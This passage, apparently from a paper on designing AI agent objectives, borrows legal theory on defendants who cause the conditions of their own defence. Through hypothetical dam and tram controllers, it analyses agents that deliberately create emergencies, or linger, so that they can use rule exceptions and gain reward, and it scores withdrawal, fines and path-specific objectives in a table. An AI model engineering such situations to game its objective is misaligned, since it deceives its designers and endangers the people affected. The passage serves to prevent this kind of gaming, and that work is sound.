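Robinson would let everyone keep the defence and would punish the earlier act instead. The penalty would depend on what the person intended or foresaw at that time. Someone who started the forest fire to burn an enemy's field would be guilty of intentionally burning the field, even though burning it had become the right thing to do. Someone who was only aware of the risk would be guilty of recklessness.

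His main reason is that withdrawing the defence would punish the act that saves the town. It would also let the field's owner lawfully stop the person from burning it. And if two people set fire to the field side by side, only one of them would be committing a crime.

Larry Alexander, who devised the case of the endangered group one person short of the threshold, thinks there is no theoretical problem once we judge each act at the time it happened. *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (Alexander 2011) describes a woman who wants to flood her enemy's farm. She blows up a dam upstream of the farm and a town, then diverts the water onto the farm, which saves the town. In his view, she was right to divert the water, and arguably had a duty to because she had caused the danger. She is guilty only for the explosion.

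Alexander also has a useful test for people who provoke an attack and then defend themselves, which is to ask whether a bystander who knew the whole story would be justified in helping them. The same test works for a machine. A second controller that had no part in causing the emergency should clearly divert the water to save the town, so it is hard to see why the town should lose that protection just because the first controller is in charge.

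According to Christopher's *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017), criminal law usually bars a defence when the defendant contrived the conditions for it, while most theorists would allow the defence and punish the defendant for contriving them.

One obstacle to the theorists' approach is proving intent. Robinson admits that a jury can't easily infer from the burning of a field what the person intended when the forest fire began. He considers requiring defendants to prove that they had no guilty intention, but expects that the US Constitution would rule this out.

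A tram company can get better evidence than a jury, because it could train a copy of the controller that gains nothing from speeding and see whether the copy still lingers. If it does, the original probably had another reason to wait.

### One emergency, three remedies

Suppose the dam controller has let the reservoir fill too high, and a storm now threatens the town. The pumps can't move enough water to prevent a flood, but opening the gate would send the water across the farm and save the town. As before, opening the gate saves electricity worth 6 points, and breaking the rule against it loses 20. A flood in the town loses 50. The town would have been safe if the controller had done its job competently.

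The designer can withdraw the exception, keep it but penalize the earlier act, or use a path-specific objective. Once the emergency is real, each remedy gives the following scores.

| Remedy | Open the gate | Leave it shut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the exception, with a 20-point penalty | −14 | −50 | town saved |
| Withdraw the exception under Lex | uses an exception the controller caused | complies | town floods |
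| Keep the exception and fine the earlier act | 6, less the fine | −50, less the fine | town saved |
| Path-specific, recalculated now | 6 | −50 | town saved |
| Path-specific from the start, permission-only cut | −14 | −50 | town saved |
| Path-specific from the start, full cut | −14 | 0 | town floods |

Withdrawing the exception deters a controller that sees the withdrawal coming. If an accident or a bad forecast still causes an emergency, the people in the town may suffer for the controller's mistake. The controller would accept a 20-point penalty, but Lex ranks the rule above any amount of reward, so under Lex the controller lets the town flood. The designer could prevent this by making the town's safety a norm as well, but that protects only the people the designer thought of. Withdrawal is also dangerous when the score leaves out the flood, because opening the gate then scores −14 and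 leaving it shut scores 0.

Fining the earlier act does not discourage the controller from saving the town, because the fine is the same whether or not it does. The difficulty is detecting the act. A fine of just over 4.4 points stops the original tram from lingering only if the company detects it every time. If the company detects one case in four, the fine has to exceed 17.6 points, which is a severe penalty for a wrongly accused tram.

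A path-specific objective removes in advance any gain from causing the exception, so it doesn't depend on catching anyone. Whether the exception stays usable depends on the default. The controller has permission to open the gate if it recalculates the default from the present, but not if the default is competent work from the start of the night. In the second case, it still opens the gate under the permission-only cut, despite the penalty, but leaves it shut under the full cut because that cut ignores the real flood.

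Recalculating saves the town but also lets the tram that waited for passengers speed on every run. A compromise that Robinson attributes to the legal scholar George Fletcher suggests a way to avoid this. People who caused the emergency would keep their defence but pay compensation for the harm. A designer could likewise let the agent use an exception that it caused, but cancel what it gains for itself. Opening the gate would then score 0 instead of 6, still far better than −50. The tram would gain nothing by speeding after a wait, unless its score separately counted the benefit to passengers of getting home sooner. This version still needs a record of who caused the exception, but mistakes in the record do less harm. A controller wrongly blamed for the storm would lose 6 points but still open the gate.
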